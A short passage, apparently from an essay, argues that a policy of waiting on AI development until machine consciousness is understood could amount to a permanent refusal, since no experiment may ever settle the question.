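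Waiting also makes sense only if people can learn what they need to know in the meantime. Research can probably make machines safer, but nobody knows what experiment would show whether a machine is conscious. If no such test is possible, people who agreed to wait for the answer would be refusing permanently without having decided to.
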